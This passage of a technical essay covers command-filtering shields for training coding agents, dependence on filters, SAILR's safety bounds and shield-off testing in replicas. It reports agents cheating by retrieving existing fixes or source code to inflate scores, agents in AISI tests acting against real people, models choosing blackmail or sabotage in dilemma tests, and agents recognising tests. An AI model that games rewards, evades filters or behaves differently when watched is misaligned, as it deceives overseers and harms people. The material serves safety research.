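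| | The agent needed the command | The agent didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| The command was harmless | Narrow the rule | Low priority |
| The command would have done harm | Supply a safe alternative | Keep the rule |

**Reviewers can estimate needless blocks per rollout by labeling a sample.** Suppose that in 10,000 rollouts the network rule blocked commands in 2,000 and the `pkill` rule in 500. Reviewers label 100 blocks for each rule, and find that 30 of the network blocks and 60 of the `pkill` blocks stopped harmless commands that the agent needed. The estimates are then 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 rollouts with a needless network block and 500 × 0.6 = 300 with a needless `pkill` block, or 0.09 needless blocks per rollout in total. The `pkill` rule has the higher error rate, but the network rule causes twice as many needless blocks. With only 100 labels per rule, the network rule's 600 could plausibly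 be anything from about 420 to 780.

*Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and sending email, and the system's default settings blocked none of them. Because the sample is small, the actual rate of false blocks could still be nearly 6%, which would mean about six needless refusals in a rollout of 100 commands.

With its strictest settings, the same system blocked 18 of the 50. A classifier trained to recognise malicious text caused 14 of these errors by misclassifying ordinary tool calls as attacks. Its confidence score was at the maximum each time, so raising its threshold would not have helped. Labelling the blocks, rather than only counting them, reveals this kind of fault.

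In an isolated replica, the developer can compare the agent's success rate with and without each rule, using the same version of the agent and the same tasks. If the agent solves about half the tasks, it takes roughly 800 rollouts per condition for a five-percentage-point difference to exceed twice its standard error. Testing only the tasks where the rule has blocked something makes the effect larger and easier to detect.

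This comparison can go wrong when two rules block the same route, because removing either one alone changes nothing. In 11 of the 32 tasks whose original solution failed, both the network limit and the limits on files or privileges had broken it. Any rule that looks harmless on its own should therefore be tested again together with the other rules that block the same route.

The second danger is that an agent may succeed without the rule by cheating. *Arctic-SWE* reports that a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 50% to 65% when it was given access to the network and the project history. But in 19 of the 39 successful rollouts with that access, the agent had looked up the existing repair or downloaded outside source code. A developer who saw only the 15-point gain might have concluded that the rules were too strict.

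The test also measures only the immediate effect on an agent that has already adapted to the rule. To measure the effect on learning, the developer needs two short training runs from the same starting point.

**The developer can narrow the rule or supply an alternative.** The package proxy in *Arctic-SWE* is a good alternative to open internet access because it serves the most common legitimate need. In place of `pkill python`, the developer could add a tool that stops only processes the agent started. The refusal should name the alternative. In one statistics task, the usual source of R packages refused requests in 31 of 36 runs, and agents tried one mirror after another until they discovered that a permitted library had the package. A line in the error message naming that library would have made the search unnecessary. MENTOR's results also support refusals that suggest a permitted call.

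Hints can also make rare successes common enough to learn from. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving a coding agent hints on tasks it had never solved. The hints covered what to inspect without revealing the solution, and the agent's success rate on those tasks rose to about 20%. At that rate, 83% of eight-rollout groups would contain at least one success. These hints addressed mistakes in the agent's work, not blocked commands, so a refusal message might help more or less.

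After each change, the developer should test the filter on all commands that reviewers have labelled harmful, to confirm that the narrowed rule still blocks them. The developer then repeats the audit, because the agent will now try different approaches and trigger different rules.

### Relaxing the rules as the agent improves

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a shield can relax its threshold as the agent improves and tighten it if new behaviour approaches unsafe regions. For a coding agent, the developer could start with a short list of permitted programs and add others once the agent uses those well.

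The convergence results for shielded learning assume a fixed shield, so they don't cover a run in which the rules change. Changing the rules can also distort training with GRPO, which compares rollouts of the same task within a group. If four rollouts in a group ran under the old rules and four under the new ones, the second four may score better only because they had more tools. The developer should therefore change the rules only between groups.

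A run of rollouts without a harmful attempt is limited evidence that the agent is ready. After 10,000 clean rollouts, the true rate of harmful attempts could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be about 930 harmful attempts across the 3.1 million sandboxes that Amazon's service created in two weeks. The log may also be clean because the agent has learned to evade the filter.

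A more capable agent may need stricter rules, including some that a weaker agent would never trigger. In the open sandboxes of *Arctic-SWE*, the 27-billion-parameter model looked up existing repairs much more often than a 9-billion-parameter model did.

### Rules that should stay strict

Whether to relax a rule depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a rule lowers the success rate by five percentage points and each success is worth 1, so the rule loses 0.05 per rollout on average. If a mistake would only ruin a disposable sandbox, a harm of 1, the rule is worth keeping only if it prevents such a mistake in more than 5% of rollouts. If a mistake would publish customer records, and the developer puts that harm at 100,000, the rule is worth keeping if it prevents more than one leak per two million rollouts.

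No developer could show by trial that the risk is below one in two million, because that would take about six million rollouts without a leak, nearly twice what Amazon's service ran in those two weeks, and the trial itself would put the records at risk. When nobody can undo the harm, the rule has to stay strict even if every block in the log was needless. The developer can still make the rule hinder the agent less by providing a safe alternative, such as a replica with invented customers.

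Developers also need to be careful with rules that protect the reward. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents in training obtained the original source code through the project history, download commands, the package installer and Python's networking functions. In response, the developers blocked all outgoing connections except those to listed services. *Arctic-SWE* points out that a developer can correct an inflated test score by tightening the environment, but has to retrain a model that has learned to look up the answers.

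Some tasks will remain impossible under a strict rule, like the seven that Davidovich and colleagues found. They refused to add exceptions for individual tasks, because that would have tailored the rules to the test. In training, the developer can remove such tasks from the training set to avoid wasting computing time on them. The agent then gets no practice at that kind of work, so the developer should record which skills the rule has excluded.

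## Testing the trained agent without the shield

An agent may do no harm during training because it has learned to avoid dangerous commands, or because the shield blocked every one it tried. The difference matters when someone runs the agent with weaker rules or none.

A developer can check whether an agent has learned to avoid dangerous commands by running it after training without the shield, in a replica environment where it can't do real harm. Suppose the agent proposed `pkill python` in 5% of rollouts before training, and the shield blocked it every time. If the rate is 0.1% after training, that would suggest the agent has learned to avoid the command. If it is still 5%, the shield prevented harm during training but didn't teach the agent to avoid the command.

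Training may also have raised the rate. If the shield's refusal message lists the agent's own processes by number, proposing `pkill python` is a quick way to find a hung server, and training can reinforce it. Without the shield, an agent that has come to rely on being blocked would end other people's programs more often than the untrained model would.

### Dependence on a filter

Researchers who train robots and spacecraft have reported this kind of dependence several times. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a learner may perform badly once its filter is removed. They cite earlier work by Li, Kalabić and Chu (2018), by Wang (2022), and by Dunlap and colleagues (2023), who studied satellite docking. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' own drone experiments, larger penalties for corrected actions reduced violations after the filter was removed but never eliminated them.

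In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, and tested them with and without a filter. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target.

The table shows how often agents trained with PPO and one type of filter docked successfully. Each row averages ten agents that started from different random seeds.

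| Task | Penalty for each intervention | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the agents succeeded every time with or without the filter, so dependence isn't inevitable. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that it sometimes forms. Even identically trained agents differed, depending on the random seed. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, an algorithm that can also learn from actions its current policy didn't choose.

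Penalizing the agent for each intervention made it less likely to depend on the shield but didn't rule this out. The penalty was very small, at 0.001 points per intervention compared with 1 point for docking, and an episode had at most 1,000 steps. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

The agents that did best when tested without a shield were usually those that had trained without one and lost points for actual violations. But they had to break the rules to learn them, and the main reason for using a shield is to prevent violations during training.

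An agent's dependence on the shield does no harm if the shield always stays on. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a simulated controller decides how to steer and how long to wait before its next adjustment. On one balancing task, it could wait an average of 0.31 seconds when trained with a shield and a penalty for interventions, and 0.17 seconds when trained without them. The paper presents the shield as a safety floor that the controller can use after training, so the design depends on the shield staying on.

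### Training a robot to work without its filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to train policies that need no filter afterwards. During training, their filter replaces each unsafe movement with the nearest safe one, and the learner receives a penalty that depends on how unsafe its proposed movement was. They compared using both with using the filter alone, the penalty alone, or neither. The learner had to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and each result covers 1,000 random layouts.

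| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the learner trained with only the filter did worse than a learner with no safety training. Its success rate with the filter on was nearly 99%, so a developer who tested it only that way would have missed the problem.

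Most of the safe behaviour that remained without the filter came from the penalty. Training with both the filter and the penalty, rather than the penalty alone, raised success in tests without the filter by 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 layouts. The gain was clearer when movement was randomly disturbed, with 91.7% success against 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

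Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have steered it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a robot without the safety training caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations.

Even the best policy in the table failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it. The penalty used to train it depended on the distance between the proposed movement and the safe one, and there is no equivalent distance between shell commands.

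Training with a filter can also lead a learner to propose safer actions on its own. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, safety fell slightly when the learner didn't train through the filter's corrections. The paper suggests that this learner proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to learn a good filter.

### SAILR: a bound on the danger that remains

The experiments suggest that penalties can teach a learner to avoid interventions, but they give no guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove a guarantee for their method, SAILR. It limits both how much reward the learner loses because of the shield and how unsafe the learner can be once the shield is removed.

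SAILR needs a backup policy, μ, that can take over and keep the learner safe, for example by braking a vehicle to a halt. The backup policy doesn't have to earn any reward. SAILR also needs an estimate, *Q̄*(*s*, *a*), of the probability of eventual harm if the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and the backup policy chooses every action afterwards.

The shield intervenes when the proposed action is more dangerous than handing over control immediately:

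$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The threshold η sets how much extra risk the rule allows. Suppose the chance of harm is 3% after the proposed action and 1% if the backup policy takes over now. The difference is 2 percentage points, so a rule with a threshold of 1 point intervenes. When the backup policy would almost certainly fail too, the difference is small and the rule allows the learner's action.

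The learner trains on an altered version of the task, which Wagener and colleagues call a surrogate. There, an intervention ends the episode and gives the learner a reward of −1. The backup policy actually takes over and steers the agent to safety, but the trainer leaves those steps out of the learning data. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the surrogate.

Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and γ is again the discount factor. The two bounds are

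$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

$$D(\hat\pi) \le \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

Here π̂ is the learned policy running without the shield, and π* is any policy to compare it with, such as the best safe one. *V* is the expected total reward, and *D* is the probability of harm, with later failures counting for less. *P*(π*) is the probability that the rule would intervene against π*. *Q̄*(μ) is the estimated danger of following the backup policy from the start, and σ is the most the estimate can understate the danger at one step. ε is the gap between the learned policy's score and the best possible score in the surrogate.

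With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. If the rule would interrupt the best safe policy with a probability of 1%, the learned policy earns at most 2 points plus ε less than that policy. Suppose also that the backup policy fails 0.1% of the time, σ and η add up to 0.0001, and ε is 0.05. The probability of harm without the shield is then at most 0.1% + 1% + 5% = 6.1%. Most of this bound comes from ε, even though the learned policy is within 0.05 points of the best score.

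The ε term is easy to explain if we ignore discounting. Each time the learned policy triggers an intervention, it loses at least 1 point compared with a policy that chooses a permitted action instead. A policy within ε of the best score can therefore trigger interventions in at most a fraction ε of its episodes. In all other episodes the shield never acts, so removing it has no effect.

A larger penalty tightens the safety bound. With a penalty of 10, the bound becomes ε/10, so it falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the loss of reward is still at most 1.1 points plus ε. But a large penalty may make the surrogate harder to learn, which would increase ε.

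### The assumptions, applied to a coding agent

The surrogate resembles an approach described earlier, in which the trainer ends the rollout when a command is blocked and scores it below an ordinary failure. A coding agent, for example, could receive a reward of 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing them and −1 for a blocked command.

A backup policy is easy to find because taking no further action is safe in a fresh sandbox, unless something like a pending purge is already under way. The theorem also requires the set of forbidden actions to be what Wagener and colleagues call "partial", meaning that it leaves the learner at least one permitted action in every state. A command filter meets this requirement if it always lets the agent submit its work.

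The danger estimate is a much bigger problem, because σ has to cover its worst error in any state. If a filter treats a disguised deletion as harmless, σ is close to 1. With γ at 0.99, even an error of one percentage point raises the bound to 100%, which rules nothing out.

The proof also assumes that a harmed system stays harmed and earns no further reward. A coding agent can wipe a shared cache and still pass its tests, so the trainer would have to detect the damage and withhold the reward.

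Nobody knows ε for a language-model agent either, because the developer can't know the best possible score in the surrogate, and GRPO isn't guaranteed to get near it. If the best possible agent would score 0.8 and the trained agent scores 0.6, ε is 0.2, and the bound allows forbidden commands in up to 20% of unshielded rollouts.

Finally, the bounds compare the policy with and without the shield in the same environment. A customer's computer with different tools and tasks is a different environment, so the theorem doesn't apply there even if its other assumptions hold.

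### SAILR's experiments and a misleading safety record

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots trained with PPO. One earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay inside an area smaller than the circle. The other, a two-legged runner called a half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep part of its body within a set height range.

On the first task, SAILR earned more reward than three established methods and was safer both during and after training. On the second, it broke the rules far less often than those methods during training, and afterwards it performed about as well as CPO, the method Wagener and colleagues single out for comparison.

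In the half-cheetah task, one version of the shield checked only the predicted height immediately after the proposed action. It allowed no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the shield. Another version, which planned several steps ahead, produced policies that stayed safe.

Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule sometimes reacted so late that it forbade every available action. The learner then had no acceptable action to learn from, and rewards earned earlier in an episode could outweigh the penalty. A perfect safety record with the shield on therefore doesn't show that the agent will be safe without it.

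### Which safety training carries over in language models

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that sandboxed training can change how language-model agents respond to danger. They trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. The sandbox answered confirmation requests with "yes" or "no" at random, and the agent earned the reward only if it obeyed the answer. The training also covered tools whose output contained hidden malicious instructions.

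The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own malicious requests | 0.9 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 99.2 |
| The researchers' own sensitive requests | 0 → 97.3 | 0 → 86.2 |
| Public benchmark of risky requests | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
| Public benchmark of ordinary tool calls | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |

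The agents did almost perfectly on the researchers' own malicious requests but much worse on risky requests from other sources. Both agents improved on the researchers' own test of useful work, but the larger one became worse at ordinary tool calls on the public benchmark.

Training against one danger didn't reliably protect against another. When the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model only on harmful requests from users, its vulnerability score for malicious tool output rose from 12.4 to 51.4. After training on both dangers, the score fell to 3.0. Similarly, the agent trained by Tu and Tu stayed within its authority only on familiar kinds of tasks.

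Anthropic compared several kinds of safety training in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

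Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without calling any tools, also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the large one, and the model trained on it did better on a separate, broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on cases like those in a test can improve the test score without making the model safer in general, which makes remaining problems harder to detect.

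They also found that earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations made the model behave better in the dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the user's request. Varying the training environment can therefore help a model apply what it learned to new situations.

Penalizing an agent for running `pkill python` is much like training on the test. The agent may learn to avoid that command without learning that other people's programs run on the same machine. The experiments suggest that explaining the reason and varying the tools could help, though they used ethical dilemmas, which are very different from routine shell work.

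How well training generalizes may also depend on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical safety fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents each had trained on beforehand. Testing one model without the shield is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both trained with the same shield.

None of these experiments trained an agent behind a shield. The direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on the same tasks, one with a shield and one without, and then test both without a shield. No published study appears to have done this, so nobody can say how often language-model agents come to depend on the shield, as the spacecraft and the simulated navigator did.

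### Setting up the shield-off test

The replica has to contain what the shield normally protects, such as a shared cache, other programs on the same machine and a customer database with invented customers. Its passwords should work only on copies of the real services, and it should have no connection to the outside.

When the developer removes the shield inside the replica, the barriers around the replica must stay in place. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of agents' hacking skills in which the agents had internet access. In a small number of runs, they used that access to act against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the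 tests.

Four sets of runs on the same tasks can separate the possible outcomes.

| Runs | What to count | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, shield on | Blocked proposals, and harmful effects that the shield missed | How often the agent still tries, and where the shield has gaps |
| Trained agent, shield off | Forbidden commands that ran, and their effects | What happens when nothing stops the agent |
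| Model before training, shield off | The same | Whether training changed the agent's behaviour |
| Agent trained without the shield, shield off | The same | Whether the shield itself made the agent better or worse |

The last set is expensive because it requires a second training run, which may be dangerous unless it takes place entirely in replicas. A developer who only wants to know whether one agent is safe can omit this set.

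The matched runs are useful because, until the first block, the agent reads the same text and chooses commands with the same probabilities whether or not the shield is on. This holds if the shield leaves permitted commands unchanged and the prompt doesn't reveal whether the shield is on. So if 2% of shielded rollouts contain a blocked command, about 2% of unshielded rollouts should run a command the shield would have blocked.

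If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the agent is probably detecting the shield in some other way, such as from a tool's description or a short delay before each command. To distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate, the developer needs about 1,200 independent runs of each kind, if the gap must exceed twice its standard error.

The unshielded runs also show what the agent does after its first forbidden command. It may notice the damage and repair it, or run the same command 20 more times. Shielded runs can't show this, because the agent reads a refusal and tries something else. As in training, the developer should measure damage using the operating system's log rather than the shield's rules.

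Action masking prevents the model from proposing forbidden calls in shielded runs, so only runs without the mask show how often it completes one.

**The tasks should give the agent a reason to misbehave.** If the agent never encounters a hung server, it has no reason to run `pkill python`, so the absence of that command is weak evidence that the agent has learned to avoid it. Some tasks should make the forbidden command the quickest way to succeed, and others should include tools that the agent never saw in training. If the agent has learned to avoid `rm -r` on shared folders, the test could offer a database command or a cloud storage rule that deletes the same data. Performance can fall far when someone else writes the test, as Sha and colleagues' results show.

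For a fair comparison, coding agents trained with and without the shield also need the same tasks, time limits, prompts and amount of training. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that some had given the shielded learners easier starting positions or more careful tuning. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

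### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 unshielded runs without a single harmful command. If the true probability of harm is *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

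A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 harmful events in a million uses. The developer would need about three million runs without a harmful event to bring the upper bound on this rate down to one in a million.

The runs are also rarely independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and all attempts at a task tend to turn out the same way, the test provides little more information than 100 independent runs, and the upper bound is close to 3%. Adding tasks therefore provides more information than adding attempts at the same tasks.

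Difficult tasks can make the result more informative. Suppose every test run strongly tempts the agent to use a forbidden command, but only one real use in 100 does. If the agent is harmless in the other 99, an upper bound of 0.1% per tempting run becomes an upper bound of 10 in a million real uses. The accuracy of this bound depends on how well the developer estimates how often temptations arise and how closely the test imitates them.

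Even a single harmful run is usually worth investigating, however low the rate. The transcript may show that the agent misunderstood who owned a folder, which a clearer tool description could fix, or that it knew the action was forbidden and took it anyway.

### Agents that suspect a test

Testing the agent without the shield assumes that it behaves the same way in a test as in real use. But an agent may recognise a test, for example because its training data described a similar one. Kutasov and colleagues ruled out this cause by experimenting on models whose initial training took place before Anthropic published the dilemmas.

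If an agent is more careful whenever it suspects a test, the test can underestimate how often it would run dangerous commands in real use. The test could also overestimate this, because an agent that believes it is in a harmless replica may see no reason to avoid a destructive command.

One response is to analyse separately the runs in which the agent expressed no suspicion of being tested. If it expressed suspicion in 90% of 3,000 runs, only 300 would remain. With no harmful events in those 300, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be about 1%, ten times the bound for the full set. This bound would still be uncertain, because an agent can suspect a test without saying so. Monitoring may not make up for this uncertainty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of unreleased models, that several properties that let monitors catch an agent's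 misbehaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

The agent should be less likely to suspect a test if the replica is more realistic. A folder called `production_secrets` beside an instruction not to open it is an obvious trap. The developer can instead build the replica from recorded work, with ordinary file names, unfinished projects and plausible customer data, and mix the tempting situations with many routine tasks.

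The developer can also avoid the problem by collecting evidence from real use with the shield on. Users give the agent real tasks, the shield prevents the harm it recognises, and the log records every blocked command. A session runs the same way with or without the shield until the first block, so the share of sessions with a blocked command estimates how often the agent would have run such a command without the shield. This estimate covers only commands the shield recognises, so the developer still needs the replica to detect the others.
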